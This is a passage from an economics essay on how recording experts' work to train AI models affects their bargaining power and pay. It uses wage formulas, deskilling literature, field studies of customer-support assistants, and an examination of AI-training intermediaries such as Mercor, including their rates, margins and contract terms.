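Cullen and colleagues' theory describes a single firm that records its own staff. Mercor's clients instead use hired professionals to train models that any employer can use. The wage formula extends easily to this case because it depends only on the quality of the AI, not on whose records trained it.

Suppose 1,000 people do the same job for many different employers, each producing 100 and earning 50. A developer hires five of them to write demonstrations and uses these to build a model that can produce 60 in any vacant job. If the model costs employers almost nothing, all 1,000 wages fall to 20. Together the workers lose 30,000 per period, and the 995 who weren't hired never had a chance to refuse or ask for a fee.

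The five who were hired each lose 30 per period, so a fee totaling 150 per period would compensate them. They might accept even less, because anyone who expects the developer to find somebody else has no reason to refuse. The developer can therefore pay a tiny fraction of the total harm the records cause.

The economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found the same pattern in 2022 for personal data. *Market Design for AI* (2026) explains that when people's data are correlated, each person who sells also reveals something about the others, so people sell more than is good for them as a group. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes that that work also implies a fall in the price of the information. Lawyers' reviews of software contracts are correlated in much the same way, since how one lawyer handles a liability cap is a good guide to how another would.

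Freelance journalists have taken work training AI models. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, some of the advertised jobs involve producing "detailed top-tier original content" to improve a model's performance. Experts who only check a model's answers may also be helping to improve it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls this the "Codifier's Curse", because each time an expert solves a problem that the AI could not, the solution becomes training data, and scarce experience turns into software that can be copied.

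The wage also depends on the developer's price. If the developer charges 20 per post, an employer's fallback is worth 40 instead of 60, and the wage is 30 instead of 20. Competition between developers would lower the price and, with it, wages. An employer can gain from the model without buying it, as long as both sides of the negotiation know that the employer could buy it.

Employees with a lot of local knowledge are safer for now, because the developer could not buy that knowledge from contractors. They lose some of that protection if their employer buys the general model and trains it further on its own staff's interaction traces.

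### Other jobs

Cullen and colleagues assume the worker could earn nothing elsewhere, which is true of few lawyers. Suppose the worker could earn 30 elsewhere. Without AI, the wage is 30 + 0.5 × (100 − 30) = 65. With an AI worth 60, it is 30 + 0.5 × (100 − 60 − 30) = 35. The AI still lowers the wage by 30, but the worker can leave and earn 30 however good the AI becomes.

That floor holds only if the recording stays inside one firm. If other employers get the same AI, the worker's alternatives also get worse. If the job elsewhere now pays only 10, the wage falls to 10 + 0.5 × (100 − 60 − 10) = 25. A worker recorded by their own employer can therefore be in a stronger position than one whose whole profession faces a model from an outside developer.

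*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) simulates how the floor under wages can disappear. At first, small firms that employ people survive alongside firms run by AI and keep wages up. Once AI becomes good enough at coordinating large organisations, the AI firms undercut the human employers, which close, and wages drop to what people could get without working for any of these firms. Even a small employer can keep wages up for everyone, so its closure can lower wages much more than its share of output would suggest. The simulation uses invented numbers to show that an abrupt fall is possible, and does not estimate how likely it is.

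### An AI that helps the worker

The theory's most important assumption is that the AI replaces the worker, so each job produces either the worker's output or the AI's, whichever is greater. But a law firm with more contracts than it can review could use both. The lawyer would then still add 100 and could still bargain for 50. The AI's output lowers the lawyer's wage when work is limited, because it leaves less for the lawyer to add.

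The AI might also make the lawyer more productive. Suppose it would still produce 60 alone, but a lawyer who uses it produces 130 instead of 100. The gain from employing the lawyer is 130 − 60 = 70, and the wage is 35, so the lawyer earns 30 percent less despite producing 30 percent more. The wage rises above 50 only if the AI adds more to the lawyer's output than it could produce alone, which here means the lawyer has to produce more than 160. At 180, the wage would be 60.

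*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) treats AI as a replacement for knowledge that can be written down, which people mostly get from school, and as a complement to practical experience. If written-down knowledge and experience cannot easily replace each other, making the first cheaper raises the share of output that comes from the second. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, expect mixed effects. AI could reduce the value of many people's expertise while raising that of a few, or it could let more people with suitable training do legal and medical work that was previously closed to them.

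Recording makes the optimistic case harder to rely on. An AI that has read only textbooks does not replace a lawyer's practical judgement and may make it more valuable. Demonstrations and interaction traces are meant to capture that judgement too. The better they do so, the closer the AI comes to producing without the lawyer what it now helps the lawyer produce.

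## What happens to pay and skill once expertise has been captured?

Harry Braverman feared a similar outcome for factory and office workers in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which started a long dispute about deskilling. Deskilling means changing a job so that it needs less skill, which reduces the worker's control or pay. Economists have since measured how productivity, wages and hiring change when machines take over part of a job, though few of those machines learned from workers' records.

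### Braverman and his critics

Braverman argues that a wage buys a worker's time, not a fixed amount of work, so the employer's profit depends on who controls the pace and the method. Craftsmen who know the job better than their managers control both. Managers therefore try to gather the craftsmen's knowledge, as Taylor advised, and move planning to an office, leaving workers only to carry out the plan. Since nobody on the shop floor then understands the whole job, managers can dictate each step.

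Dividing a job also makes it cheaper, as the English mathematician Charles Babbage pointed out in 1832. Suppose a contract review takes ten hours, and two of them need a lawyer at \$100 an hour while the other eight need only an assistant at \$25. A lawyer doing all of it costs \$1,000, while a lawyer and an assistant together cost \$400. Employers can go further by building the method into machinery, as with numerical control, one of Braverman's main examples. He expected offices as well as factories to end up with a few people who plan and many whose jobs anyone could learn quickly.

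Official statistics seemed to contradict Braverman, because the share of Americans in jobs classed as at least semi-skilled had grown. He replied that the label meant little, since many "semi-skilled" machine operators had learned their jobs in weeks. His reply does not answer critics who point to entirely new skilled work. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, find that new kinds of work create new areas of expertise that employers pay extra for. Skill can therefore fall in one trade while it rises in the economy as a whole. But Autor and Thompson note that new expertise usually benefits different people from those whose old expertise has lost its value.

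Braverman also deliberately left out how workers respond. The economist Richard Edwards argued in *Contested Terrain* (1979) that employers kept changing their methods of control partly because workers fought each one. The strike at Lynn, for example, changed the pay rate without changing the machines.

Other critics doubted that managers always want tight control. In *Industry and Labour* (1977), Andrew Friedman described "responsible autonomy", a strategy in which managers give workers some freedom in return for loyalty and flexibility. They do this mainly for workers they could not easily replace. The sociologist Michael Burawoy, who ran machines in a factory near Chicago in the 1970s, saw operators turn their piece-rate quotas into a game. He argued that the small freedoms the game required won their cooperation.

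Recording affects Friedman's objection in two opposing ways. If a model makes a lawyer easier to replace, the firm has less reason to grant the lawyer freedom in return for loyalty. But a firm that wants new examples of good judgement has to give someone the freedom to exercise it.

### An assistant trained on the best support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) comes closest to showing what a workplace looks like after expertise has been captured. It covers 5,172 customer-support agents at a large company that sells business software. Most of the agents were in the Philippines and answered questions from small American businesses by text chat. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, and the agent spent most of it working out what was wrong.

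An AI company had trained a version of GPT-3 on past customer chats, each labelled with how long it took and whether the agent solved the problem. It gave extra weight to chats by top performers, hoping the model would pick up habits that are hard to write down, such as when to ask another question before offering a solution. While an agent chatted with a customer, the model suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could ignore the suggestions, and followed 38 percent of them on average.

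The software company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because its budget was limited and only two people ran the training sessions. The researchers could therefore compare agents who had just received the assistant with colleagues still waiting for it. Access raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by about 15 percent, an increase of 0.30 from an average of 1.97.

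Nearly all of this gain went to weaker and newer agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more issues per hour, and the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Agents with less than a month in the job improved by 0.7 issues an hour, while those with more than a year did not improve. With the assistant, a newcomer did as well after two months as an unassisted agent did after more than six.

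The best agents resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats, and their customers were a little less satisfied. Even so, like the other agents, they followed the AI's suggestions more often over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the suggestions may have distracted them or tempted them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt top performers' work.

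If the top agents copy the assistant's suggestions, the assistant could eventually get worse, because the AI company kept training it on those agents' chats and later versions would learn from its own suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no such decline during their study. Agents who received a later version gained about as much in their first month as agents who received an earlier one.

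The agents do not seem to have lost skill. During occasional outages of the assistant, agents who had been using it still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The benefit grew with months of use, and it appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Outages were rare, so the estimates are rough. Brynjolfsson and Li (2024), in *The Economics of Generative AI*, take them as a sign that the assistant did not deskill the workforce. But Braverman's concern was slightly different. An agent can become more skilled while the job comes to need less experience, which makes each agent easier to replace.

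The researchers had no data on pay. Agents earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets, and managers estimated that the bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of take-home pay. Managers thought the assistant might have raised these bonuses, but warned that companies commonly raise targets when too many agents meet them. Higher targets would be hardest on the top agents, who had gained the least speed and whose chats had helped everyone else catch up.

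Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that support agents now produce training data as well as help for customers, and that top performers are more valuable to the company because of their data. They conclude that pay policies that reward people for contributing to training "could be important", but they don't propose a scheme or an amount. The bonuses they describe rewarded measures such as chats per hour and resolution rates. One manager says that some contact centres have begun asking skilled agents to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones, which at least makes the contribution part of the job.

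The researchers also could not observe what happened to the number of jobs. They estimated that the company could have answered the same questions with 12 percent fewer hours of work. But if better support led more customers to ask for help, the company might have needed more agents.

### Which part of the job the machine takes

Experts' pay does not always fall when novices get faster. According to Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025), the effect depends on whether automation removes the hard or the easy part of a job. They treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks that one person must do. If automation removes the easy tasks, the remaining job is harder on average, so fewer people qualify for it and wages rise. If it removes the hard tasks, more people qualify, and wages fall while employment grows.

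Their main examples are two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks used to record transactions and reconcile bank statements, but they also solved problems that required training. Once software did the basic bookkeeping, those problems took up more of their day. For inventory clerks, the routine calculations and record-keeping were the hardest part of the job, and the work left after computers took them over was mostly counting, weighing and stocking.

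| | Hourly wage, 1980 | Hourly wage, 2018 | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | \$13.07 | \$18.17 | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Inventory clerks | \$14.30 | \$12.43 | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |

Autor and Thompson examined how wages and employment changed with the expertise required in 303 American occupations. They compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018, matching tasks by meaning to see which had disappeared or been added, and scored each task by its vocabulary. Rare words that belong mostly to one field, such as engineering or plumbing, counted as signs of expertise. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its inflation-adjusted wages rose by about 18 percent, and when it fell, wages fell in proportion. Employment fell in occupations that came to require more expertise and grew in those that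 came to require less.

Scoring expertise by vocabulary underrates executives, because descriptions of their jobs use vague phrases such as "prepare plans". Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because clerks became more productive and fewer were needed to meet demand.

Automation's effect on an occupation can reverse over time. At Amazon, inventory software first took over much of the thinking in warehouse jobs, which became simple and plentiful. Now that the company is trying to automate more of the physical work, Autor and Thompson expect that there could be fewer of these jobs, but that they could be more technical and better paid.

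Older software mostly took over work that programmers could write down as rules, but a model trained on demonstrations can also take over work that requires judgement. If it learns to spot dangerous clauses and leaves lawyers to format and send the contract, the theory predicts more reviewers at lower pay. If it drafts standard clauses and leaves lawyers to negotiate, the theory predicts fewer lawyers at higher pay. Developers who seek out records of top performers, as the support company's supplier did, are trying to capture the expert part of the work.

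### Discounts for work already on record

Translators have dealt with stored expertise since the 1990s. A translation memory is a database that pairs each original sentence with its translation. When a new document arrives, software looks for identical or similar sentences and offers the old translations. Agencies commonly pay translators less for sentences with a match, and least for exact repeats.

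Suppose an agency pays 10 cents a word for new text, 6 cents for close matches and 3 cents for exact ones. A 10,000-word manual contains 3,000 new words, 3,000 in close matches and 4,000 in exact matches. The translator earns \$300 + \$180 + \$120 = \$600, instead of the \$1,000 the job would pay without the discounts.

Some of the difference reflects time saved. If the manual now takes 60 percent as long to translate, the translator earns the same per hour as before and just has less work. If checking the old sentences is slow and the manual takes 80 percent as long, hourly pay has fallen by a quarter. The discount alone is not enough to tell which has happened. Either way, a record of past work can directly affect the price of the next job. The agency or its client often keeps the translation memory, so a translator may accept a discount because of sentences he or she wrote for them earlier.

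Clients can also press prices down without holding any records of the person they hire. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, model how this happens when firms standardise work. Braverman is one of their starting points. They distinguish automation, in which a machine replaces the worker in a task, from commoditization, in which the worker still does the task but anyone could do it about as well. Let ω be a worker's own know-how, z the quality of the firm's technology and s the share of tasks that the firm has standardised. The job's output is

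A = z^s × ω^(1−s)

Suppose one worker has four times the know-how of another and, with no standardisation, produces four times as much. When the degree of standardisation, s, is 0.5, the better worker produces twice as much, and when s is 0.9, only about 15 percent more. At that level, the firm has little reason to pay extra for the better worker and can fill a vacancy easily. Fukui and colleagues cite retail warehouses where a system of spoken directions cut training from two or three weeks to two or three days.

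Standardised jobs are also easier for workers to get, which improves their outside options. In the model, labour's share of total income falls only if some firms have better technology than others and the better ones standardise more. Kim (2026), in *Discussion of "The Commoditization of Labor"*, summarises one such case, in which the largest firms raise their level of standardisation, s, from 0.5 to 0.63. Their output per worker rises by more than 25 percent, but the premium they pay over small firms falls from 50 percent to 30 percent.

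Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked for the same effect on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers for short jobs. They followed 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from 2021 to early 2026. They used each freelancer's self-description, education and past jobs, ratings from earlier clients, and hourly rate to predict how many contracts the freelancer would get each quarter. They then calculated how much each factor contributed to the prediction, and compared fields where AI can do much of the work with fields where it can do little. Translation was the field most exposed to AI.

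After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, hiring in the most exposed fields fell by about 7 percent relative to unexposed ones. The combined contribution of the three measures of skill and reputation to the predicted number of contracts fell by 7.8 percent. Much of that drop is arithmetic, because the contributions have to add up to the predicted number, which was falling. The contribution of price rose by 1.1 percent despite the overall fall, which is better evidence that clients had begun to choose differently.

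By the last year of the data, the hiring advantage of people with strong profiles had shrunk by about 10 percent in the most exposed fields relative to unexposed ones, and demand had shifted from higher-priced to lower-priced freelancers by about 8 percent. Over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, the estimated shift towards cheaper freelancers was too imprecise to rule out chance. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* describes the winners as cheaper, less experienced freelancers who can use AI to improve their work, but Siddiq and Zhang did not observe who used it. They used rates posted on a single date in March 2026, though they report that rates appear stable over time, and they did not measure earnings.

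### Where the next experts come from

Novices also lose a chance to learn if a model takes over their work. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices do routine tasks for experts and accept low wages because they pick up tacit knowledge by watching the experts work. A firm that replaces a novice with a machine saves the wage but has no reason to consider the skill that the novice would have used and passed on decades later. Novices have no savings to pay for their own training. Firms therefore automate more of novices' work than is good for the economy as a whole.

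Ide estimates how much this could slow growth:

Δg = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/d))^(d/T)]

Here Δg is the loss in annual growth in percentage points, g is normal growth in output per person (2 percent), and a is the share of entry-level tasks that AI takes over. x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge (65 percent), d measures how much experts differ in what they know (0.5), and T is the number of years people spend as novices and then as experts (20 in each stage). Automating 5 percent of entry-level tasks lowers annual growth by about 0.05 points, and automating 30 percent lowers it by about 0.35. At 30 percent, a one-time gain of 7 percent from adopting AI disappears within 20 years, and by 2100 output is about 14 percent lower than without AI.

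Ide presents these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast, and leaves out any help AI gives to innovation and assumes that firms use it only to replace novices. The support agents are a counterexample because they learned faster with the assistant, but their employer still hired beginners, who talked to customers themselves. In an extension of the model, Ide finds that such assistants partly make up for missed training but can also make novices less willing to learn by doing the work.

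Employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners in some jobs. Ide cites 2025 research that found employment of early-career workers fell about 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. Other causes may contribute, since Statistics Canada found that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

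In Ide's model, cheaper machines raise the income of today's experts at the expense of later generations, but those machines do only beginners' tasks. An AI system trained on experts' own records may compete with the experts as well.

### Does any study isolate the effect of being recorded?

The published studies cited here measure how technology affects output, pay or hiring. None of them measures bargaining power, so readers have to infer any loss of it.

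| Study | What it measured | Data on changes in pay | Did the technology learn from these workers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Issues resolved, quality, staff turnover | None | Yes, especially from top performers |
| Autor and Thompson | Wages and employment by occupation | Yes, 1980 to 2018 | Mostly no, programmers wrote the software |
| Siddiq and Zhang | Who got hired | None on earnings; posted rates appeared stable | Unknown |

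A change in pay alone would not show whether workers had lost bargaining power. Inventory clerks may earn less because more people can do the job, because each clerk's work is worth less, or because employers now keep a larger share of what the work produces. Only the last is necessarily a loss of bargaining power. Even a support agent who earns 5 percent more while resolving 15 percent more issues may be getting a smaller share than before. A researcher would need to know each worker's pay, what the work was worth to the employer, and what both sides could have got elsewhere.

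Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared agents who had the assistant with agents who did not. This comparison does not measure the effect of being recorded, because agents still waiting for the assistant could already have supplied chats to train it. A direct test would give two similar groups the same AI, train it on the records of only one group, and follow everyone's pay for several years.

Even that test could miss the harm if the employer can fall back on the AI when bargaining with either group. Both groups would then lose bargaining power, and if their pay fell by the same amount, the comparison would show no effect of being recorded. A better design would compare workplaces where the employer trained an AI on its staff's records with workplaces where the employer used the same AI without that training.

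## Do high hourly rates give hired experts bargaining power?

Unlike the support agents, who had no chance to name a price for the chats that trained their employer's assistant, professionals who train AI as contractors can turn down a job that pays too little. In October 2026 recruiters advertised up to \$400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, \$170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and \$120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers \$400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Whether such rates give these professionals bargaining power depends on who is buying, what they give up in the contract, and how long the demand lasts.

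### Many sellers and few buyers

AI developers usually find these professionals through intermediaries. Kim, in *Mercor*, an investor's report from February 2026, describes six of the main ones.

| Intermediary | Started | Original business | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | 2023 | Matching foreign engineers with companies | \$614 million in the first half of 2026 |
| Surge AI | 2020 | Training data | \$1.2 billion in 2024 |
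| Handshake | 2014 | Job site for college students | Nearly \$1 billion a year, at its 2026 pace |
| Scale AI | 2016 | Data labelling | About \$870 million in 2024 |
| Turing | 2018 | Matching programmers with companies | About \$300 million a year |
| micro1 | 2022 | Recruiting with an AI interviewer | \$100 million a year, at its December 2025 pace |

The figures for Mercor and Handshake come from The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* and a companion article. The Information also reports that Handshake's annual revenue from AI training was at most \$10 million twelve months earlier, so demand has grown very fast.

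Four of the six began by finding people jobs, and a long list of candidates is still much of what they sell. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that its network has more than five million experts. According to the research firm Sacra, about 30,000 of them, or roughly one in 170, work in a given week. An expert who refuses an offer may therefore have many rivals, though far fewer in a rare specialty.

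There are few buyers. Makers of large general-purpose models supplied about 91 percent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, and its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These buyers can switch suppliers quickly. When Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI in June 2025, OpenAI and Google stopped working with Scale. Meta later paused its own work with Mercor after a security breach. A contractor can lose a project over a dispute between companies, however good the work is.

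### What the expert gets and what the intermediary keeps

Mercor's website gave an average rate of \$86 an hour in January 2026, with listings from \$10 for some bilingual work to \$150 for finance, as Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*, reports. A listing from later in the year, Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, offers \$50 to \$60 for writing research questions and answers. At the other extreme, a few contractors earn \$1,000 an hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make \$1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*

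Rates also differ a lot between platforms. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compares platforms' median advertised rates for jobs open to US residents. On 4 December 2026, the highest median in law, medicine and finance was Surge AI's \$300 an hour, and the lowest was Volga Partners' \$24. Some of that gap must reflect different tasks and qualifications. But if even part of it is for similar work, experts could gain more by shopping around than by negotiating with one platform.

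A high hourly rate doesn't produce a high income if there are few hours. Mercor pays contractors about two thirds of its revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Two thirds of its first-half revenue of \$614 million is about \$410 million, or \$15.7 million a week. Shared among 30,000 people, that is about \$525 each per week, or six hours of work at \$86 an hour. The number of contractors is approximate, and a higher number would make the average smaller. Some people work full weeks, but for most this seems to be a sideline.

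At the same two-thirds share, if an expert gets \$86, the client pays roughly \$129 and Mercor keeps roughly \$43, from which it pays for recruiting, screening and staff. Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27 percent in 2025 to 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and it forecasts 56 percent by 2030. If the client still paid \$129 and experts' pay were the only direct cost, a 56 percent margin would leave the expert with \$57. Mercor could also reach that margin without cutting anyone's rate, by selling more software and ready-made data that use fewer expert hours. Innodata (2026), a publicly traded competitor, already reports an adjusted gross margin of 49 percent.

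In China, experts may get much less of what the buyer pays. Data vendors there have quoted 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about \$150 to \$440) for one record of a user's behaviour and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a complex task, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). But vendors often pass orders down through several subcontractors. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes an order worth 5 million yuan for which the price per item had dropped to between 1.5 and 3 yuan by the time it reached the last subcontractor. Workers labelled only the first 5 percent of the items carefully, and the rest of the data was filler.

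Buyers have responded by training one version of a model with a vendor's data and another without it, comparing the two, and blacklisting vendors whose data adds nothing. Buyers therefore learn roughly what a batch of records is worth, but the experts who made the records usually do not, which makes it hard for them to know how much to ask for.

### The usual contract

Katya, a writer who used a pseudonym for fear of retaliation, had lost her marketing job to ChatGPT when Mercor offered her work. Her story appears in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature by the American journalist Josh Dzieza. She had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software before joining several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria. The managers referred to the buyer only as "the client".

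Two days after she started, the project stopped, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been saving for the deposit on a flat. When Mercor offered her another project, she accepted. The introductory call was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed, and she worked until she could not stay awake.

Much of micro1's expert agreement is standard. According to the company's *understanding your expert agreement*, experts are independent contractors who pay their own taxes and insurance. They "irrevocably assign all worldwide rights" in what they make and give up moral rights, such as the right to have their name on it. They must keep the client's identity and the existence of the agreement secret, even after the work ends.

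Mercor's contractors also sign over their rights. They can read each agreement first, including any clauses on exclusivity or competing work, and decline to sign. They track their hours with a program called Insightful. Mercor does not convert contracts into permanent jobs, and its listings warn that projects may end early. Handshake is a partial exception because it employs about 800 experts full time.

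Of these terms, the limits on dealing with clients probably weaken an expert's bargaining position most while the work lasts. An October 2024 version of Mercor's *Terms of service* barred contractors from working for any client that Mercor had introduced to them, during the contract and for two years afterwards. If a client pays \$129 an hour and Mercor keeps \$43 of it, the client and the expert would each be \$21.50 an hour better off dealing directly at \$107.50. The clause protects Mercor's margin by barring such deals. It might not hold up in California, where Mercor has its headquarters, because the state voids many restrictions on where people may work. Even so, experts cannot approach a client whose name they never learn.

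Intermediaries have a reason to object to direct deals, because they pay to find and screen people whom a client could then hire away. An AI company may also prefer one supplier to thousands of separate contracts. These services justify some fee, though not necessarily a third of the price.

Confidentiality makes it harder for experts to use one project to get a better rate on the next. Mercor's *On LinkedIn and Professional Networks* allows contractors to say that they worked for "Mercor Intelligence" and describe the project in general terms, but not to name the client as an employer or discuss specifics. A lawyer who wrote excellent rubrics for a leading AI company could not tell a rival company whom they were for. Secrecy about the client also makes it harder for contractors on different projects to discover that they work for the same buyer.

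The risk of sudden cancellation matters most to people with no other income. A contractor can leave as freely as the client can, but the client has thousands of possible replacements, and Katya had a deposit to pay. Monitoring software probably has less effect on the rate itself. It mainly stops contractors from billing for time they did not work.

A contractor who signs over the rights to the work cannot later withdraw the batches already delivered or license them to another developer, and has no property right on which to base a demand for royalties. Signing over the rights does not directly lower the hourly rate, and the contractor can still ask for a higher rate before starting another batch.

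### Does the work end when the model has learned?

Dzieza, whom Longreads quotes, expects each of these jobs to last only until machines can mimic the skill. People take years to develop expertise, so they will eventually run out of skills to sell. A cancellation like Katya's is consistent with this, but her client may have changed its plans or run out of budget.

The history of the business is better evidence. Data contractors used to spend most of their time labelling pictures and text. Buyers now want difficult tasks, grading rubrics and simulated workplaces in which a model can practise. Programming shows where this might lead. Software can check whether code runs, so a model can improve by trial and error without a person grading each attempt. Developers pay lawyers and bankers for rubrics partly because no such check exists for a legal memo. Once a developer can check memos against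 a rubric, it needs fewer hours from the lawyer who wrote the rubric. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces.

Foody expects the opposite, that demand for specialised knowledge will grow as models improve, because every job will need its own AI agent. In support, Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* reports that public tests of AI agents cover at least one task in only 208 of 923 American occupations, and in only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Much work therefore has no good public test, but that doesn't mean developers will pay for one in every occupation, and Mercor profits if investors believe they will.

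Mercor also expects to sell to a wider range of clients, with startups and large companies bringing in more revenue by 2028 than the makers of general-purpose models. If so, experts would have more potential buyers, which should help them, provided they can find out who the buyers are.

### The "No Last Mile" model

*No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed argument that the work will last. It argues that captured skill goes out of date, so someone has to keep renewing it. Ali Ansari, the first author, is chief executive of micro1, one of the intermediaries in the table above. The paper lists no affiliations, though it mentions "our platform data". His company benefits if people believe demand is permanent, which is a reason to examine the paper's assumptions closely.

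In the model, some people produce ordinary goods and services. Others do "structured human-data work", such as writing rubrics, auditing answers and handling exceptions. This work builds up a stock of AI capability, k. Every year a fraction δ of the stock becomes obsolete, because laws change, customers ask new questions or a software update breaks an old test. So

k next year = (1 − δ) × k + η × L

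where L is the number of people doing data work and η is how much capability each of them adds. More capability makes the whole economy more productive, and a 1 percent increase in k raises output by about γ percent. People move between the two kinds of work until both pay the same. In the long run, the share of the workforce doing data work is

s = γδ / (γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ))

Here α is capital's share of income, and r is the rate at which people discount future income. Suppose γ is 0.05, δ is 0.16, α is 0.35 and r is 0.04. Then γδ is 0.008, the other term is 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.13, and s is 0.008 / 0.138, or 5.8 percent. In the US labour force of about 170 million, that would be nearly ten million people.

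Ansari and colleagues drew 200,000 random combinations of values from ranges they considered plausible. The average share was 5.85 percent, which they summarise as 5 to 7 percent. The results vary more widely than that, with a tenth below 3.1 percent and a tenth above 8.5 percent. The table below changes one value at a time from the example above.

| Case | γ | δ | Share of workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
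| Example above | 0.05 | 0.16 | 5.8% |
| Nothing goes out of date | 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| Half as much goes out of date | 0.05 | 0.08 | 4.9% |
| Half of everything goes out of date each year | 0.05 | 0.50 | 6.6% |
| Capability matters less to output | 0.02 | 0.16 | 2.4% |
| Capability matters more to output | 0.08 | 0.16 | 9.0% |

The fourth row is close to the prediction by XCON's maintainers that half of its rules would change each year. Even at that rate, the share hardly changes. As long as some skill goes out of date, the share depends much more on γ, the effect of capability on output, than on how fast that happens. Ansari and colleagues chose the range for γ as a cautious guess, and nobody has measured γ for this kind of work.

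A bigger problem is that the model comes close to assuming its conclusion. Only human work adds to k, and output is proportional to k raised to the power γ. If everyone stopped doing data work, k and the economy's output would both shrink towards zero, so the model always keeps some people doing it. If AI systems had enough capability from other sources, such as public text or practice in simulated workplaces, the formula would no longer apply and the share could be zero. In the medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, AI-written rubrics already did about as well as human-written ones when the AI had good reference answers.

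The basic point about upkeep still seems right to me. But a firm's own employee could do this work by correcting the AI's mistakes during the day, and Ansari and colleagues count that as data work too. A share of 6 percent would therefore not mean that 6 percent of workers could sell their expertise to AI companies.

Lasting demand does not imply high pay either. In the basic model, data work pays exactly what other work pays. In a longer version, experts earn more in fields that are new to AI or hard to staff. As a field matures, each further improvement adds less, and the work moves to other fields. This is close to what Dzieza predicts for any one skill, even though total demand survives. A tax lawyer cannot easily become a cardiologist when the work in tax law runs out. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out platforms' market power and contracting problems, the main things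 an expert would need to know about before negotiating.

### What a high rate is worth

Developers often have to pay experts a high rate because those experts already have well-paid work. Suppose a practising lawyer can earn \$300 an hour from clients, and an hour of the lawyer's time is worth \$500 to a developer. If they split the gain evenly, the rate is \$400. For an unemployed copywriter who could earn \$20 an hour elsewhere and whose time is worth \$100 an hour to the developer, the rate is \$60. Only the lawyer can comfortably turn the work down. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates, as well as people with full-time jobs who do this work on the side.

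The lawyer's advantage comes from what clients will pay, and it can shrink. If models learn enough law to push the lawyer's ordinary rate down to \$200, an even split gives the lawyer \$350 for an hour of recording, even though that hour is worth as much to the developer as before. If the developer also needs fewer new legal examples by then, the recording rate falls further.

A rate of \$400 therefore shows that the skill is scarce today, but the fee may still be too small to cover what the lawyer loses later. A hundred hours at \$400 brings in \$40,000. If the resulting model gives the lawyer's regular employer a better substitute and lowers the lawyer's salary by \$25,000 a year, as in the bargaining example at the start, the fee covers about 19 months of the loss. Turning down the work would not have helped, because the developer could have hired another lawyer from the list.

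## What have data workers fought over, and what have they won?

If a developer can replace a lawyer from a list of applicants, it can replace most other data workers even more easily, so few of them gain anything by refusing work individually. Data workers have instead gone to court, complained to regulators and joined unions, usually after a company cut their pay or shut them out of a platform. They have won some money and a few lasting improvements. Hardly any of their disputes have been about who controls the records or who profits from the models.

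### Employee or contractor

Most of the American lawsuits ask a court to treat data workers as employees. Employees have a right to a minimum wage and, in many jobs, overtime pay, and federal law protects them if they organise. Independent contractors have none of these rights. Contractors who agree on a minimum rate may even break antitrust law, which treats them as separate businesses fixing a price. Whether data workers can legally bargain together therefore depends partly on how they are classified.

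California presumes that a worker is an employee. Under the state's "ABC test", described in King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, a company can overcome that presumption only by proving that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing that kind of work.

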